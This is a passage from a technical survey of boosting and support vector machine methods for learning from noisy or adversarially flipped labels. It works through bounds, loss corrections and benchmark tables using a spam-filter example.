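MadaBoost's bound is 2/(κa²) rounds, close to SmoothBoost's. Watanabe and Domingo could prove it only for a version with gentler updates, and only if the advantages of the weak rules never increase from one round to the next. They consider this assumption natural because the remaining problem gets harder, and point out that the algorithm can always treat a better rule as if it were only as good as the previous one. They prove that MadaBoost tolerates random classification noise, but not that it tolerates malicious noise.

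SmoothBoost must be given the advantage a in advance, whereas AdaBoost is adaptive, meaning it adjusts to the accuracy of each rule as the rule arrives. *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning* (Gavinsky, 2003) introduced the first booster that is both smooth and adaptive. Gavinsky also combined boosters in a "tandem" that takes the fewest rounds possible, up to constant factors, and is as smooth as possible, up to logarithmic factors.

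In 2009, Boaz Barak, Moritz Hardt and Satyen Kale found another way to make smooth boosting as fast as AdaBoost, up to a constant factor. Their booster first updates all weights by multiplication, without a cap. If the total is then below κm, it multiplies all weights by a common factor and lowers any above 1 to 1, choosing the factor so that the total is exactly κm. Suppose ten forgeries each have a weight of 0.5 and 990 clean emails each have a weight of 0.01, so the forgeries make up 34% of the total. With κ = 0.05, the total has to rise to 50. A factor of about 4 raises each clean email's weight to about 0.04, while each forgery's weight stops at 1. The forgeries then account for 10 of the 50 units, or 20%.

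Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell (2020), in *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting*, adapted this booster to differential privacy. A learning algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. Capping the weights keeps any single example from influencing the weak learner much, which helps with privacy just as it helps against forgeries. Bun and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the vector z of Servedio's averaging weak learner to hide the remaining influence.

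The halfspace learner of Bun and colleagues tolerates random classification noise at a rate of order εγ, far below the rates that efficient learners can handle without a privacy requirement. They also show how privacy can ensure that a rule works on fresh data. They expect this argument to extend to arbitrary corruption of randomly chosen examples, but not to an adversary who sees the whole sample, because the corrupted examples could then reveal information about the others.

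The table compares the bounds on the number of rounds. For Impagliazzo's algorithm, it ignores constant factors.

| Booster | Cap on a single weight | Bound on rounds | κ = 0.05, a = 0.1 | κ = 0.001, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | None | ln(1/κ)/(2a²) | 150 | 350 |
| Impagliazzo | 1/(κm) | 1/(κ²a²) | 40,000 | 100 million |
| MadaBoost | 1/(κm) | 2/(κa²) | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| SmoothBoost | 1/(κm) | 2/(κa²√(1 − a)) | 4,200 | 211,000 |
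| Bun and colleagues | 1/(κm) | 16 ln(1/κ)/a² | 4,800 | 11,000 |

The newer method has no advantage over SmoothBoost at a target error of 5%, because its constant is larger, but it is much faster when the target error is very small. Its dependence on κ and a is the best possible in general. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) shows that, for some class of targets, any booster must call the weak learner at least on the order of log(1/κ)/a² times. It also describes a booster that needs significantly fewer calls for certain structured classes.

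*QuantumBoost* (Abbas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the capped rescaling of Barak, Hardt and Kale with a quantum algorithm to reduce the time per round, and rescales only once every several rounds. Its running time grows with 1/√κ, compared with at least 1/κ for the best earlier smooth boosters, but the time spent running the weak learner grows with 1/a⁴ instead of 1/a². The algorithm also assumes a quantum computer that can read a large memory quickly, which the researchers acknowledge is very hard to build. The main theorems concern speed and accuracy on correctly labelled data, so they don't raise the tolerable noise rate.

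### What smoothness costs in examples

A smooth booster requires its weak learner to succeed only on smooth distributions, whereas AdaBoost requires it to succeed on any weighting. This matters for malicious noise because no weak learner can succeed on a weighting that consists mostly of malicious examples. For some classes, moreover, the only known weak learners are for smooth distributions.

*The sample complexity of smooth boosting* determines how many more examples this weaker assumption requires. Suppose the weak learner needs m₀ examples to reach advantage a on any smooth distribution. Existing smooth boosters then need about m₀/a² examples to reach 99% accuracy. The paper constructs classes for which no algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors, even with correct labels and unlimited computing time. If the weak learner succeeds on every distribution, about m₀/a examples are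 enough. With a = 0.1, that is about 10m₀ examples instead of 100m₀.

This difference does not mean that AdaBoost needs fewer examples in practice. The method that needs only m₀/a examples takes too long to run, and nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm could need so few. The known efficient boosters for arbitrary distributions also need about m₀/a² examples, so among efficient boosters, capping the weights does not increase the number of examples in the known bounds.

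## What can boosting guarantee when labels are wrong but the examples are genuine?

SmoothBoost tolerates forged emails, but only at noise rates far below its target error. If every email is genuine and only the labels can be wrong, boosting can work at much higher noise rates. Its accuracy then depends on how the labels went wrong and on the weak learner, because every such theorem assumes a weak learner that already tolerates some noise.

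### Random noise: down to the noise rate

*Boosting in the presence of noise* (Kalai and Servedio, 2005) studies random classification noise. Its booster adapts an algorithm by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester that builds a branching program. An email enters at the top, and a weak rule at each junction sends it one way or the other until it reaches a leaf, where it gets that leaf's majority label. The booster repeatedly splits a leaf with a new weak rule, and it keeps the program small by merging leaves with similar proportions of spam. A false label has little influence because it only slightly shifts the proportions at a leaf, whereas AdaBoost can increase a mislabelled email's weight exponentially.

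If a share p of the emails at a leaf is spam, the booster measures the leaf's uncertainty as 2√(p(1 − p)). The majority label's error is at most half the uncertainty, so reducing the uncertainty also reduces the error. But a rule can satisfy the definition of a weak learner without giving the booster any new information. At a leaf where 80% of emails are genuine, for example, the rule "everything is genuine" has an error of only 20%. The booster therefore gives the weak learner a sample that is half spam and half genuine. A rule with advantage a on that sample cuts the leaf's uncertainty by at least a fraction 2a², or 2% for a = 0.1.

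Balancing is harder when labels are noisy. Suppose a leaf holds 200 spam and 800 genuine emails, and 5% of each have false labels. The booster discards 80% of the emails labelled "genuine" and keeps all those labelled "spam", which leaves 192 emails of each true class. However, 40 of the genuine emails have false labels, compared with 2 of the spam emails. To even this out, the booster changes about one in six of the "spam" labels to "genuine". Each class then has about 33 false labels, so the weak learner receives balanced data with 17% ordinary random noise.

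The closer p is to the noise rate η, the more noise this procedure adds. At p = 6%, the weak learner would have to learn from labels with a noise rate of 45%. The booster therefore stops splitting any leaf where the rarer class makes up less than η + ε/2 of the emails. The majority label misclassifies at most that share of the emails in such a leaf. Splitting the other leaves further reduces their total contribution to the error to ε/2, so the final clean error is at most η + ε.

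### Why no efficient booster goes further

Suppose only 40 of 1,000 emails are spam and 5% of labels are false. On average, 38 spam emails and 48 genuine ones are labelled "spam", so most emails with that label are genuine. The booster cannot assemble a large balanced sample, and the weak learner can keep predicting that every email is genuine.

Kalai and Servedio turn this into a proof by constructing a weak learner that has the target built in but outputs it only when nearly half of its sample consists of distinct spam emails. If a booster repeats a few emails many times to get round this, the weak learner outputs a hypothesis that gives each repeated email its majority label and labels every other email genuine.

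The booster must also be unable to find the target on its own, so the proof uses pseudorandom targets, which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. Such targets exist exactly when one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their existence is unproven, though most of cryptography relies on it. A black-box booster can run the weak learner on any data but cannot inspect its code. If one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box booster can guarantee a clean error below η by any fixed amount.

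This limit does not apply to algorithms designed for a particular class of functions, such as those that learn halfspaces to any accuracy under random noise. It also does not apply to a booster with unlimited time, which could try every guess about which labels are false.

A small change to the weak learner also removes the barrier. Kalai and Servedio define an "okay learner" as one whose rule has an error of at most ½ − a when spam and genuine mail count equally, even if the sample is unbalanced. A rule that labels everything genuine has a balanced error of exactly ½, so it no longer qualifies. The booster doesn't have to rebalance the data, and its clean error can fall below any chosen ε.

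The new condition rules out some strange weak rules. Suppose an email is spam if it contains all three of certain words, each of which appears independently in half of emails. A rule that labels an email spam when all three words are absent is wrong on only a quarter of emails, yet it misses every spam email and has a balanced error of 57%.

### Massart noise: the cap replaces the noise rate

*Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gave the first efficient booster for Massart noise, where each label's flip probability is at most η. The booster needs a weak learner that beats guessing under any Massart noise with a cap below ½ − α, for some small α. The boosted classifier's error on noisy labels is then at most η(1 + O(α)), where O(α) stands for a constant multiple of α.

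The booster caps the weight of each example, as SmoothBoost does, but the cap alone does not preserve the weak learner's guarantee. That guarantee holds only if every email is more likely to have its true label than a false one, and reweighting can break this condition. The booster gives an example with label y and current score G(x) a weight of 1 if yG(x) is negative and e^(−yG(x)) otherwise. Suppose the label of a spam email, which should be +1, flips with probability 5%. When the email's score reaches 2, copies with the true label each have weight 0.135 and copies with the false label each have weight 1, so false labels make up 28% of the email's total weight. At a score of 3, they make up 51%, and the guarantee no longer applies.

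The booster therefore withholds every email whose score is too far from zero, whatever its label. If the weak learner tolerates a cap of 49% and η is 5%, the threshold is a score of about 2.9. The booster then measures its error rate on the withheld emails. If the rate is well above η, the scores are too extreme, so the booster moves all scores back towards zero and returns the withheld emails to the weak learner. Otherwise, it makes no change. It stops when little weight remains on the emails it has not withheld. In this example, the final noisy error can be as low as about 5.4%, which puts the clean error at 5.7% or less.

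Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box booster can do substantially better. This holds even if very few labels are false. The earlier result for random noise covers only the case where every label flips at the full rate.

The argument again uses a rare class. Suppose 4% of emails are spam, and a few genuine emails, which look like all the others, each have a 5% chance of being mislabelled as spam. To balance the sample, the booster must keep only one in 24 of the emails labelled "genuine". Among the emails at risk of mislabelling, this removes most of the correct labels and none of the false ones, so 56% of their remaining labels are false. The weak learner is then no longer guaranteed to return a useful classifier. If the booster doesn't balance the sample, the weak learner can label every email genuine.

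### What a weak learner can promise against adversarial labels

No learner can satisfy the ordinary definition of a weak learner when an adversary chooses the false labels. That definition requires an error below one half on all data, but some data have labels set by fair coin tosses, which no rule can predict better than guessing. A weak agnostic learner therefore has to beat guessing only when some rule in the class C does.

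In 2001, Shai Ben-David, Philip Long and Yishay Mansour proposed the first definition of this kind. Their weak learner returns a rule with a noisy error of at most opt + β, where opt is the lowest noisy error of any rule in C and β is below one half. They showed that boosting could reduce this error for certain values of opt and β. Gavinsky later improved the bound on the boosted rule's error to opt/(½ − β) + ε. Feldman's *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) halved the main term to opt/(1 − 2β), which is the best possible.

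With opt = 5% and β = 0.3, and ignoring ε, the weak learner alone guarantees an error of at most 35%, Gavinsky's booster 25% and Feldman's 12.5%. As a smooth booster concentrates on a shrinking part of the data, the best rule's mistakes can take up a growing share of the weight. Once they reach 20% of the weight, the weak learner's error may be one half, so it can no longer help. This can happen when a quarter of the data is left. Gavinsky's bound allows for mistakes on that entire quarter, while Feldman's allows for mistakes on only half of it.

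These bounds multiply opt, so they become useless when many labels are false. *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning* (Kalai, Mansour and Verbin, 2008) avoids this by changing the definition of a weak learner. The learner must return a rule with an error of at most ½ − a whenever opt is at most ½ − α. A branching-program booster using such a learner reaches a noisy error of opt + α + ε. No booster can remove the α in general, because the weak learner may return anything when opt is above ½ − α.

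Suppose an adversary flips a fraction η of the labels and the target is in C. Then opt is at most η, so the booster's noisy error is at most η + α + ε and its clean error is at most 2η + α + ε. If the weak agnostic learner is good enough that α is small, and ε is also small, the clean error bound is close to 2η, the lowest that any deterministic rule can guarantee.

Unions of n intervals on a line are one class with a simple weak learner. Suppose spam arrives mainly in five periods of the day. A filter that marks those periods as spam disagrees with 30% of the labels, and one that marks everything as genuine disagrees with 50%. Marking all five periods therefore reduces disagreement by 20 percentage points. The reductions from each period add up to this total, so marking at least one period alone reduces disagreement by at least 4 points. In general, apart from sampling error, the best single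 interval has an advantage of at least α/(2n), which is 2 points here.

### Changing labels instead of weights

Most boosters change how often they give the weak learner each example, so the weak learner has to succeed on many distributions. In 2009, Kalai and Kanade (in *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting*) and Feldman independently found boosters that keep the distribution of examples fixed and change only the labels. The weak learner then has to succeed on only one distribution of examples, but it must do so for any labels.

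Kalai and Kanade measure a rule by its correlation with the labels, which is the share it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, or 1 − 2 × error. Their weak learner must achieve at least a fraction ρ of the best correlation of any rule in C, minus a small allowance ε₀ for sampling error. With ρ = 0.1 and no allowance, if the best rule has an error of 10%, the weak learner needs a correlation of at least 0.08, or an error of at most 46%. If the best rule's error is 45%, the weak learner's error can be as high as 49.5%. If the labels are coin tosses, the weak learner needs no correlation.

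The booster keeps a score H(x) for every email, starting at zero. In each round, it does the following:

1. It computes w = min(1, e^(−yH(x))) for each example. With probability w it keeps the label y, and otherwise it replaces y with a coin toss.
2. It runs the weak learner on the relabelled examples to get a rule g.
3. It compares g with the exact opposite of its current classifier, sign(H), and picks whichever has the higher correlation with the relabelled data.
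4. It adds the chosen rule to H, multiplied by that correlation.

At the end, the booster tests the classifiers from all rounds on held-out examples and outputs the best one.

An email labelled "spam" with a score of 1.2 has a w of 0.3, so it keeps its label with probability 30% and otherwise gets one by coin toss. This leaves it labelled "spam" with probability 65% and "genuine" with probability 35%. Coin tosses add nothing on average to any rule's correlation, so the email contributes 0.3 times its original amount, as if the booster had given it a weight of 0.3. The booster can avoid the extra randomness by using weighted copies of the email with both labels. Feldman's *Agnostic Boosting* describes the same idea as splitting each example into two copies with opposite labels and a total weight of 1.

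### Why relabelling works

The proof depends on the booster never changing a label that its current classifier gets wrong. Suppose the current classifier agrees with 800 of 1,000 email labels, and the best rule in C agrees with 900, including 750 of those 800. Their correlations are 0.6 and 0.8. If w is 0.25 for all 800 emails that the classifier gets right, its correlation falls to (200 − 200)/1,000 = 0. The best rule's correlation falls to (175 + 100)/1,000 = 0.275, so its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.275. The lead can never shrink, because relabelling reduces only the influence of emails that the classifier gets right, and no rule can beat the classifier on those emails.

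Ignoring the sampling allowance, suppose the best rule leads the current classifier by more than ε. If the best rule still has a correlation of at least ε/2 with the new labels after relabelling, the weak learner must find a rule with a correlation of at least ρε/2. Otherwise, the current classifier's correlation with the new labels must be below −ε/2, so its opposite has a correlation above ε/2. In both cases, the booster finds a useful rule to add.

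Each such step lowers a convex potential by at least ρ²ε²/29. The potential starts at 1 and can't fall below zero, so after at most 29/(ρ²ε²) rounds some classifier has a correlation within ε₀/ρ + ε of the best. With ρ = ε = 0.1, this is up to 290,000 rounds, and the final bound includes ten times the allowance ε₀.

Long and Servedio had just proved that random noise defeats boosters with convex potentials. Kalai and Kanade explain that their theorem doesn't contradict this result because their booster can add the opposite of its current classifier, which a standard booster can't do, and because a weak agnostic learner is harder to obtain than a weak learner for random noise. In their preliminary experiments, the algorithm performed much like MadaBoost, so the changes seem to matter more for the proof than in practice.

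Feldman's booster gives each email a score between −1 and 1 as an estimate of its average label. In every round, it uses the weak learner to predict the difference between the average labels and the scores, adds a small multiple of the prediction to the scores, and moves any score outside the range back to the nearest limit. Each call that succeeds with advantage a lowers the mean squared difference by at least 3a². The mean squared difference starts at 1 or less, so at most 33 calls can succeed when a = 0.1. This method alone guarantees only that the error is at most about twice the optimum. Adding the opposite of the current classifier, as in Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, removes the factor of two.

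### How many examples agnostic boosting needs

Ghai and Singh (2024) point out in *Sample-Efficient Agnostic Boosting* that, with correct labels, boosting needs about as few examples as a slow search for the best rule. Agnostic boosters originally needed far more. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm takes on the order of 1/(ρ²ε²) rounds and needs about that many fresh examples in each round to keep ε₀ small enough, for a total of 1/(ρ⁴ε⁴). Ghai and Singh reduced this total to 1/(ρ³ε³). In 2025, they reduced the number of labelled examples to 1/(ρ²ε²) by also using unlabelled ones.

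Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, reached a sample complexity of 1/(ρ²ε²) without unlabelled data, but their method takes exponential time because it runs an ordinary booster on every possible labelling of the sample. On the labelling that the best rule in C would give, the weak learner has the advantage over random guessing that ordinary boosting needs. The method then uses held-out examples to choose among the resulting classifiers. It works with any weak learner for which ρ is greater than ε₀, whereas the earlier boosters need ε₀ to shrink with ε.

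In *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026) achieved nearly the same guarantee in time polynomial in the sample size, provided the weak learner's properties are fixed. They also report a proof that agnostic boosting needs at least about 1/(ρ²ε²) examples in general.

The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and the VC dimension of the weak rules. Its last two rows assume that ε₀ is well below ρ.

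| Booster | Running time | Examples | At ρ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Kanade | Polynomial | 1/(ρ⁴ε⁴) | 1.6 billion |
| Ghai and Singh, 2024 | Polynomial | 1/(ρ³ε³) | 8 million |
| Ghai and Singh, 2025 | Polynomial | 1/(ρ²ε²) labelled, 1/(ρ³ε³) unlabelled | 40,000 labelled, 8 million unlabelled |
| Da Cunha and colleagues, 2025 | Exponential in the sample size | 1/(ρ²ε²) | 40,000 |
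| Da Cunha and colleagues, 2026 | Polynomial in the sample size for a fixed weak learner | 1/(ρ²ε²) | 40,000 |

The 2025 and 2026 algorithms of da Cunha and colleagues need fewer examples when few labels are false. If the best rule's noisy error is at most about ε, then 1/(ρ²ε) examples are enough, which is 2,000 in the table's setting.

The 2026 algorithm is still far from practical. Its bound on calls to the weak learner is of order n^(m₀+3), where n is the sample size and m₀ is the number of examples the weak learner needs. With n = 40,000 and m₀ = 100, this is about 10⁴⁷⁴. Among these methods, only Ghai and Singh's 2025 booster combines a near-optimal number of labels with a running time polynomial in all parameters, but it needs millions of unlabelled examples.

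### Do weak agnostic learners exist?

All these guarantees depend on a weak agnostic learner, and for many useful classes nobody has an efficient one. Finding one is essentially as hard as strong agnostic learning, because an efficient booster turns a weak agnostic learner into a strong one. For halfspaces under arbitrary distributions, Daniely's hardness result rules out an efficient weak agnostic learner if its assumption holds.

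A result for a harsher noise model can therefore be less useful than one for a milder model. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that weak agnostic learning is hard even for a single rectangle, a rule that accepts an email when the count of each word lies in the range set for that word. But they found a weak learner for unions of a few rectangles under Massart noise, and their booster turns it into an efficient algorithm with a noisy error of η + ε.

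The known weak agnostic learners mostly cover simple classes or rely on strong assumptions about the data. A parity depends on whether the number of "yes" values among certain features is odd or even. Kalai and colleagues gave a weak learner for parities that works under every distribution. Its running time is of order 2^(c·n/log n) for n features and some constant c, which is faster than trying every parity but not polynomial. Kalai and Kanade use a weak learner for decision trees that assumes uniformly distributed yes-or-no features and can request labels for examples it chooses. For a tree with t leaves, ρ is 1/t.

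Kalai and Kanade also give a weak learner for halfspaces over uniformly distributed yes-or-no features. It searches for the product of at most 20/ε₀⁴ features that best predicts the labels. The running time is polynomial for any fixed ε₀, but at ε₀ = 0.1 a product can contain up to 200,000 features.

No one has proved whether richer classes have efficient weak agnostic learners with a useful ρ on realistic data. A user can still run an agnostic booster with any weak learner and check on held-out data whether each new rule helps. But if the weak learner stops finding useful rules, the user can't tell whether the classifier is close to the best in its class or the weak learner has missed a useful rule.

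## How can a support vector machine learn from careless annotators?

Agnostic boosting makes no assumptions about how the labels went wrong, but it needs a weak learner that may not exist. Careless annotators are an easier problem because the chance of a false label depends only on the true class. Two numbers therefore describe all the noise: the chance ρ₊ that an annotator labels a spam email "genuine", and the chance ρ₋ of the opposite mistake. Given both flip rates, a learner can estimate the loss on the true labels without identifying which labels are false.

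### Correcting the loss

Let t = w·x be an email's score and ℓ(t, y) the loss when its label is y. We want a corrected loss ℓ̃ that equals the clean loss on average, whichever class the email belongs to. A spam email keeps its label with probability 1 − ρ₊ and a genuine one with probability 1 − ρ₋, so ℓ̃ has to satisfy

(1 − ρ₊) ℓ̃(t, +1) + ρ₊ ℓ̃(t, −1) = ℓ(t, +1)

(1 − ρ₋) ℓ̃(t, −1) + ρ₋ ℓ̃(t, +1) = ℓ(t, −1).

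These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

ℓ̃(t, +1) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(t, +1) − ρ₊ ℓ(t, −1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

ℓ̃(t, −1) = [(1 − ρ₊) ℓ(t, −1) − ρ₋ ℓ(t, +1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

Suppose annotators mislabel 30% of spam and 10% of genuine emails, so ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1. An email with a score of 0.5 has a hinge loss of 0.5 with the label "spam" and 1.5 with the label "genuine". The corrected losses are (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.5)/0.6 = 0 for "spam" and (0.7 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1.67 for "genuine". If the email is spam, the corrected loss averages 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5, which equals the hinge loss with the true label. If the email is genuine, the average is 0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5, which also equals the hinge loss with the true label.

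Stempfel and Ralaivola built their 2009 algorithm, SloppySvm, on this idea. It keeps the SVM's penalty on the length of w but replaces the hinge loss on the noisy labels with an unbiased estimate of the hinge loss on the clean labels. They showed that the resulting objective is close to the noise-free objective for all w at once, including the w the learner picks after seeing the data.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, extended the correction to other losses and proved a bound on the result. Let L be the steepest slope of the corrected loss. If the SVM restricts w to length W and all points lie in the unit ball, the w with the lowest corrected loss on n examples has a clean loss at most about 4LW/√n above the lowest possible. For the hinge loss,

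L = (1 + |ρ₊ − ρ₋|)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

which is 2 at the rates above. With a margin of γ and W = 1/γ, the lowest possible clean hinge loss is zero, so the clean error is at most 4L/(γ√n). More data can therefore bring it below any chosen ε.

For γ = 0.1 and ε = 5%, the bound is about 2.6 million examples, compared with 640,000 when all labels are correct. If both flip rates are 40%, L is 5 and the bound is 16 million. The constants are loose, but the ratios give a fair idea of how many more examples the correction requires.

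### The corrected hinge loss is not convex

The correction subtracts a multiple of one convex function from another, so the result may not be convex. At flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the corrected hinge loss for the label "spam" has a slope of −1.5 for scores below −1, −2 between −1 and 1, and −0.5 above 1. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the drop from −1.5 to −2 shows that this loss is not convex. Natarajan and colleagues point out that Stempfel and Ralaivola therefore minimised their objective with heuristics, which are not guaranteed to find the minimum.

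The average of the corrected loss over all possible data is the clean hinge loss, which is convex, so on a large sample the objective is within some small distance of a convex function. Natarajan and colleagues show that minimising the largest convex function below the objective gives a result within twice that distance of the true minimum. However, this convex function is hard to compute in general.

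Changing the loss is easier. The correction preserves convexity if the loss curves equally for both labels at every score, as the squared and logistic losses do. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yt)), differs by t between the two labels, so correcting it only adds a term linear in t. At the rates above, that term is −t/2 for "spam" and +t/6 for "genuine".

### Weighting the two kinds of mistake

Natarajan and colleagues also studied a simpler remedy that penalises the two kinds of disagreement differently. The penalty is (1 + ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2 for disagreeing with a "spam" label and (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2 for disagreeing with a "genuine" label. The average penalty on noisy labels is then a constant plus (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2 times the clean error, so it ranks rules in the same order as the clean error does.

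When users fail to report one spam email in eight, the penalty for disagreeing with a label is 0.5625 if the label is "spam" and 0.4375 if it is "genuine". The filter that misses 40 spam emails disagrees with 35 "spam" labels and 45 "genuine" ones, for a total penalty of 39.4. The filter that blocks 40 genuine emails disagrees with 90 "genuine" labels, for the same total penalty.

An SVM can apply the same weights to the hinge loss, which stays convex. Practitioners already used this method, called the "biased SVM", to learn from positive and unlabelled data. Natarajan and colleagues describe it as provably noise-tolerant, but this is true only if the SVM can choose from a rich enough set of rules. When the two flip rates are equal, the weights are equal too, and the method is an ordinary SVM.

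On Long and Servedio's four points, for example, with 10% noise and γ = 0.05, the hinge loss is lowest at w = (1, 3.8), which gives both penalisers a score of −0.14, misclassifying half of the points. Its average noisy loss is 0.66, against 0.68 for the correct rule w = (20, 0). The corrected loss averages 0.57 for w = (1, 3.8) and zero for the correct rule, so with enough data SloppySvm's objective is lower for the correct rule. The guarantee for the weighted SVM contains an extra term for the gap, on the noisy data, between the best available rule and the best possible one. A kernel SVM, which can draw curved boundaries, can make that term small, but a linear one may not.

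### Losses that need no correction

When labels in both classes are flipped at the same rate, some losses need neither a correction nor knowledge of the rate. In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) call a method noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives the same accuracy on clean data as training on clean labels. They proved that minimizing the number of mistakes is noise-tolerant, and so is minimizing the squared loss with linear rules. Under the squared loss, noise at rate η < 1/2 only multiplies the best weight vector w by 1 − 2η, so no prediction changes.

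Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, credit Manwani and Sastry with a general sufficient condition: the losses for the two labels must add up to the same constant C at every score. If they do, the average noisy loss is

(1 − η) ℓ(t, y) + η (C − ℓ(t, y)) = (1 − 2η) ℓ(t, y) + ηC,

which ranks all rules as the clean loss does. The squared loss doesn't satisfy the condition, so it isn't necessary for noise tolerance with linear rules. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that it is necessary for a stronger property, in which the loss and its corrected version rank all rules identically on every distribution, including rules that answer at random.

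Two convex functions can add up to a constant only if both are straight lines. Apart from scaling and shifting, this leaves one useful loss, 1 − yt. Van Rooyen and colleagues call it "unhinged" because it is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it because it can be negative, so a large negative loss on a correctly labelled example can offset a large positive loss on a mislabelled one.

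Among all w of a given length, the one that minimises the unhinged loss points along the average of yx. Servedio used this rule as a weak learner for SmoothBoost. It classifies the four points correctly at any noise rate below one half. An SVM finds the same rule if its length limit W is at most 1. No score can then exceed 1, so the hinge loss is never cut off and is identical to the unhinged loss.

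But a loss can be noise-tolerant and still give poor classifiers. Suppose 51% of the data lie at (0.1, 0.9) and 49% at (0.1, −0.9), all correctly labelled positive. The rule w = (1, 0) classifies them all correctly with a margin of 0.1. The unhinged loss instead gives a w in the direction of the data's average, (0.1, 0.018). Using this average as w gives the second group a score of −0.006, so the error is 49% even without noise. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) examines the accuracy of classifiers trained with this loss.

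When the flip rates are unequal, the learner needs a correction again. If 0.3 of spam labels and 0.1 of genuine labels are flipped, the noise multiplies spam's contribution to the average by 0.4 and genuine mail's by 0.8. To undo this, the learner has to count each email labelled "spam" as +2x and each one labelled "genuine" as −1.33x.

### Estimating the flip rates

A learner can work out the flip rates from emails whose true class is certain. If annotators label 70% of blatant scams "spam", ρ₊ is 30%, and if they label 10% of ordinary newsletters "spam", ρ₋ is 10%. Without such emails, the rates may be impossible to determine. If annotators label 70% of some other kind of email "spam", those emails could all be spam with a 30% flip rate, or they could be 70% spam with accurate labels. Flaska, Handy and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the clean distributions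 of the two classes when the flip rates are unknown.

An older approach estimates the noise and the classifier together. In *Estimating a Kernel Fisher Discriminant in the Presence of Label Noise*, Lawrence and Schölkopf give each example its own probability of having a flipped label. They update these probabilities with expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model.

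Natarajan and colleagues instead tried several pairs of flip rates and kept the pair with the best accuracy on held-out data. The held-out labels were also noisy, which biases the comparison when the two flip rates are unequal. The weights that would correct this bias depend on the unknown flip rates.

The effect of a wrong estimate is easy to calculate. If the learner assumes rates r₊ and r₋, the correction leaves spam with a residual flip rate of

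(ρ₊ − r₊)/(1 − r₊ − r₋),

and likewise for genuine mail. Suppose the true rates are 30% and 10% but the learner assumes 20% for both. The average loss is then what an uncorrected learner would get if 17% of spam labels were false. For genuine mail the residual rate is −17%, which means that the correction overshoots. Errors do more damage when there is more noise: with assumed rates of 40% for both classes, an error of 5 points leaves a residual rate of 25%.

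In tests on six public data sets, Natarajan and colleagues found that accuracy usually changed little when they misstated the noise rates, though it fell as the error in the rates grew. Their main results on the same data sets suggest some caution about the noisiest cases. The table shows the accuracy of the corrected logistic loss and the weighted SVM, both with a kernel, on clean labels. I have added the share of the larger class, which is roughly the accuracy of always predicting that class.

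| Data set | Larger class | Corrected loss, rates 30% and 10% | Weighted SVM, rates 30% and 10% | Corrected loss, both rates 40% | Weighted SVM, both rates 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 71% | 70% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Diabetes | 65% | 76% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Thyroid | 70% | 80% | 92% | 83% | 66% |
| German | 70% | 71% | 68% | 67% | 68% |
| Heart | 56% | 84% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
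| Image | 57% | 83% | 89% | 63% | 63% |

At 40% noise, neither method clearly beats always giving the same answer on four of the six data sets, so using a wrong flip rate can't lower accuracy much further. These data sets have only about 200 to 2,100 examples. On a two-dimensional benchmark called "banana", a kernel SVM did much better, with 90.8% accuracy without noise and 88.5% with 40% of labels flipped. An earlier method by Stempfel and Ralaivola, based on random projections, reached about 84% on the same benchmark at 30% noise.

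### An adversary with the same flip rate

The correction works because every email in a class is equally likely to be mislabelled. Suppose the 400 spam emails consist of 100 invoice scams and 300 others, and 120 of the 400 are labelled "genuine", so ρ₊ is 30% as before. Careless annotators would mislabel about 30 of the scams and 90 of the others. An adversary can mislabel all 100 scams and only 20 of the others. The table shows the average corrected hinge loss for each group if a filter scores its emails 0.5 (spam) or −0.5 (genuine).

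| Group | False labels | Corrected loss at score 0.5 | Corrected loss at score −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, careless annotators | 30 of 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Other spam, careless annotators | 90 of 300 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Scams, adversary | 100 of 100 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Other spam, adversary | 20 of 300 | 0.11 | 1.89 |
| Clean loss, either group | | 0.50 | 1.50 |

With the adversary's labels, a filter that catches all spam has an average corrected loss of 0.5 on the 400 emails, which equals its clean loss. A filter that lets the scams through has a corrected loss of 0.17, although its clean loss is 0.75. The learner therefore selects the worse filter, even though it has the exact flip rate. The adversary can also exploit the correction. At these rates, the learner gives more weight to a "spam" label than to a "genuine" one, so a genuine email falsely labelled "spam" affects the classifier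 more than it would in an ordinary SVM.

Label noise that affects some points more than others can mislead a learner even when no adversary chooses which labels to flip. Manwani and Sastry give an example with 16 points and a curved true boundary, where the best linear rule makes two mistakes and another linear rule makes four. Randomly flipping one point's label with probability 12.5% and three others' with probability 40% is enough to give the worse rule fewer expected disagreements with the noisy labels. This can't happen if some available rule is perfect on the clean data.

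### Many annotators, some of them malicious

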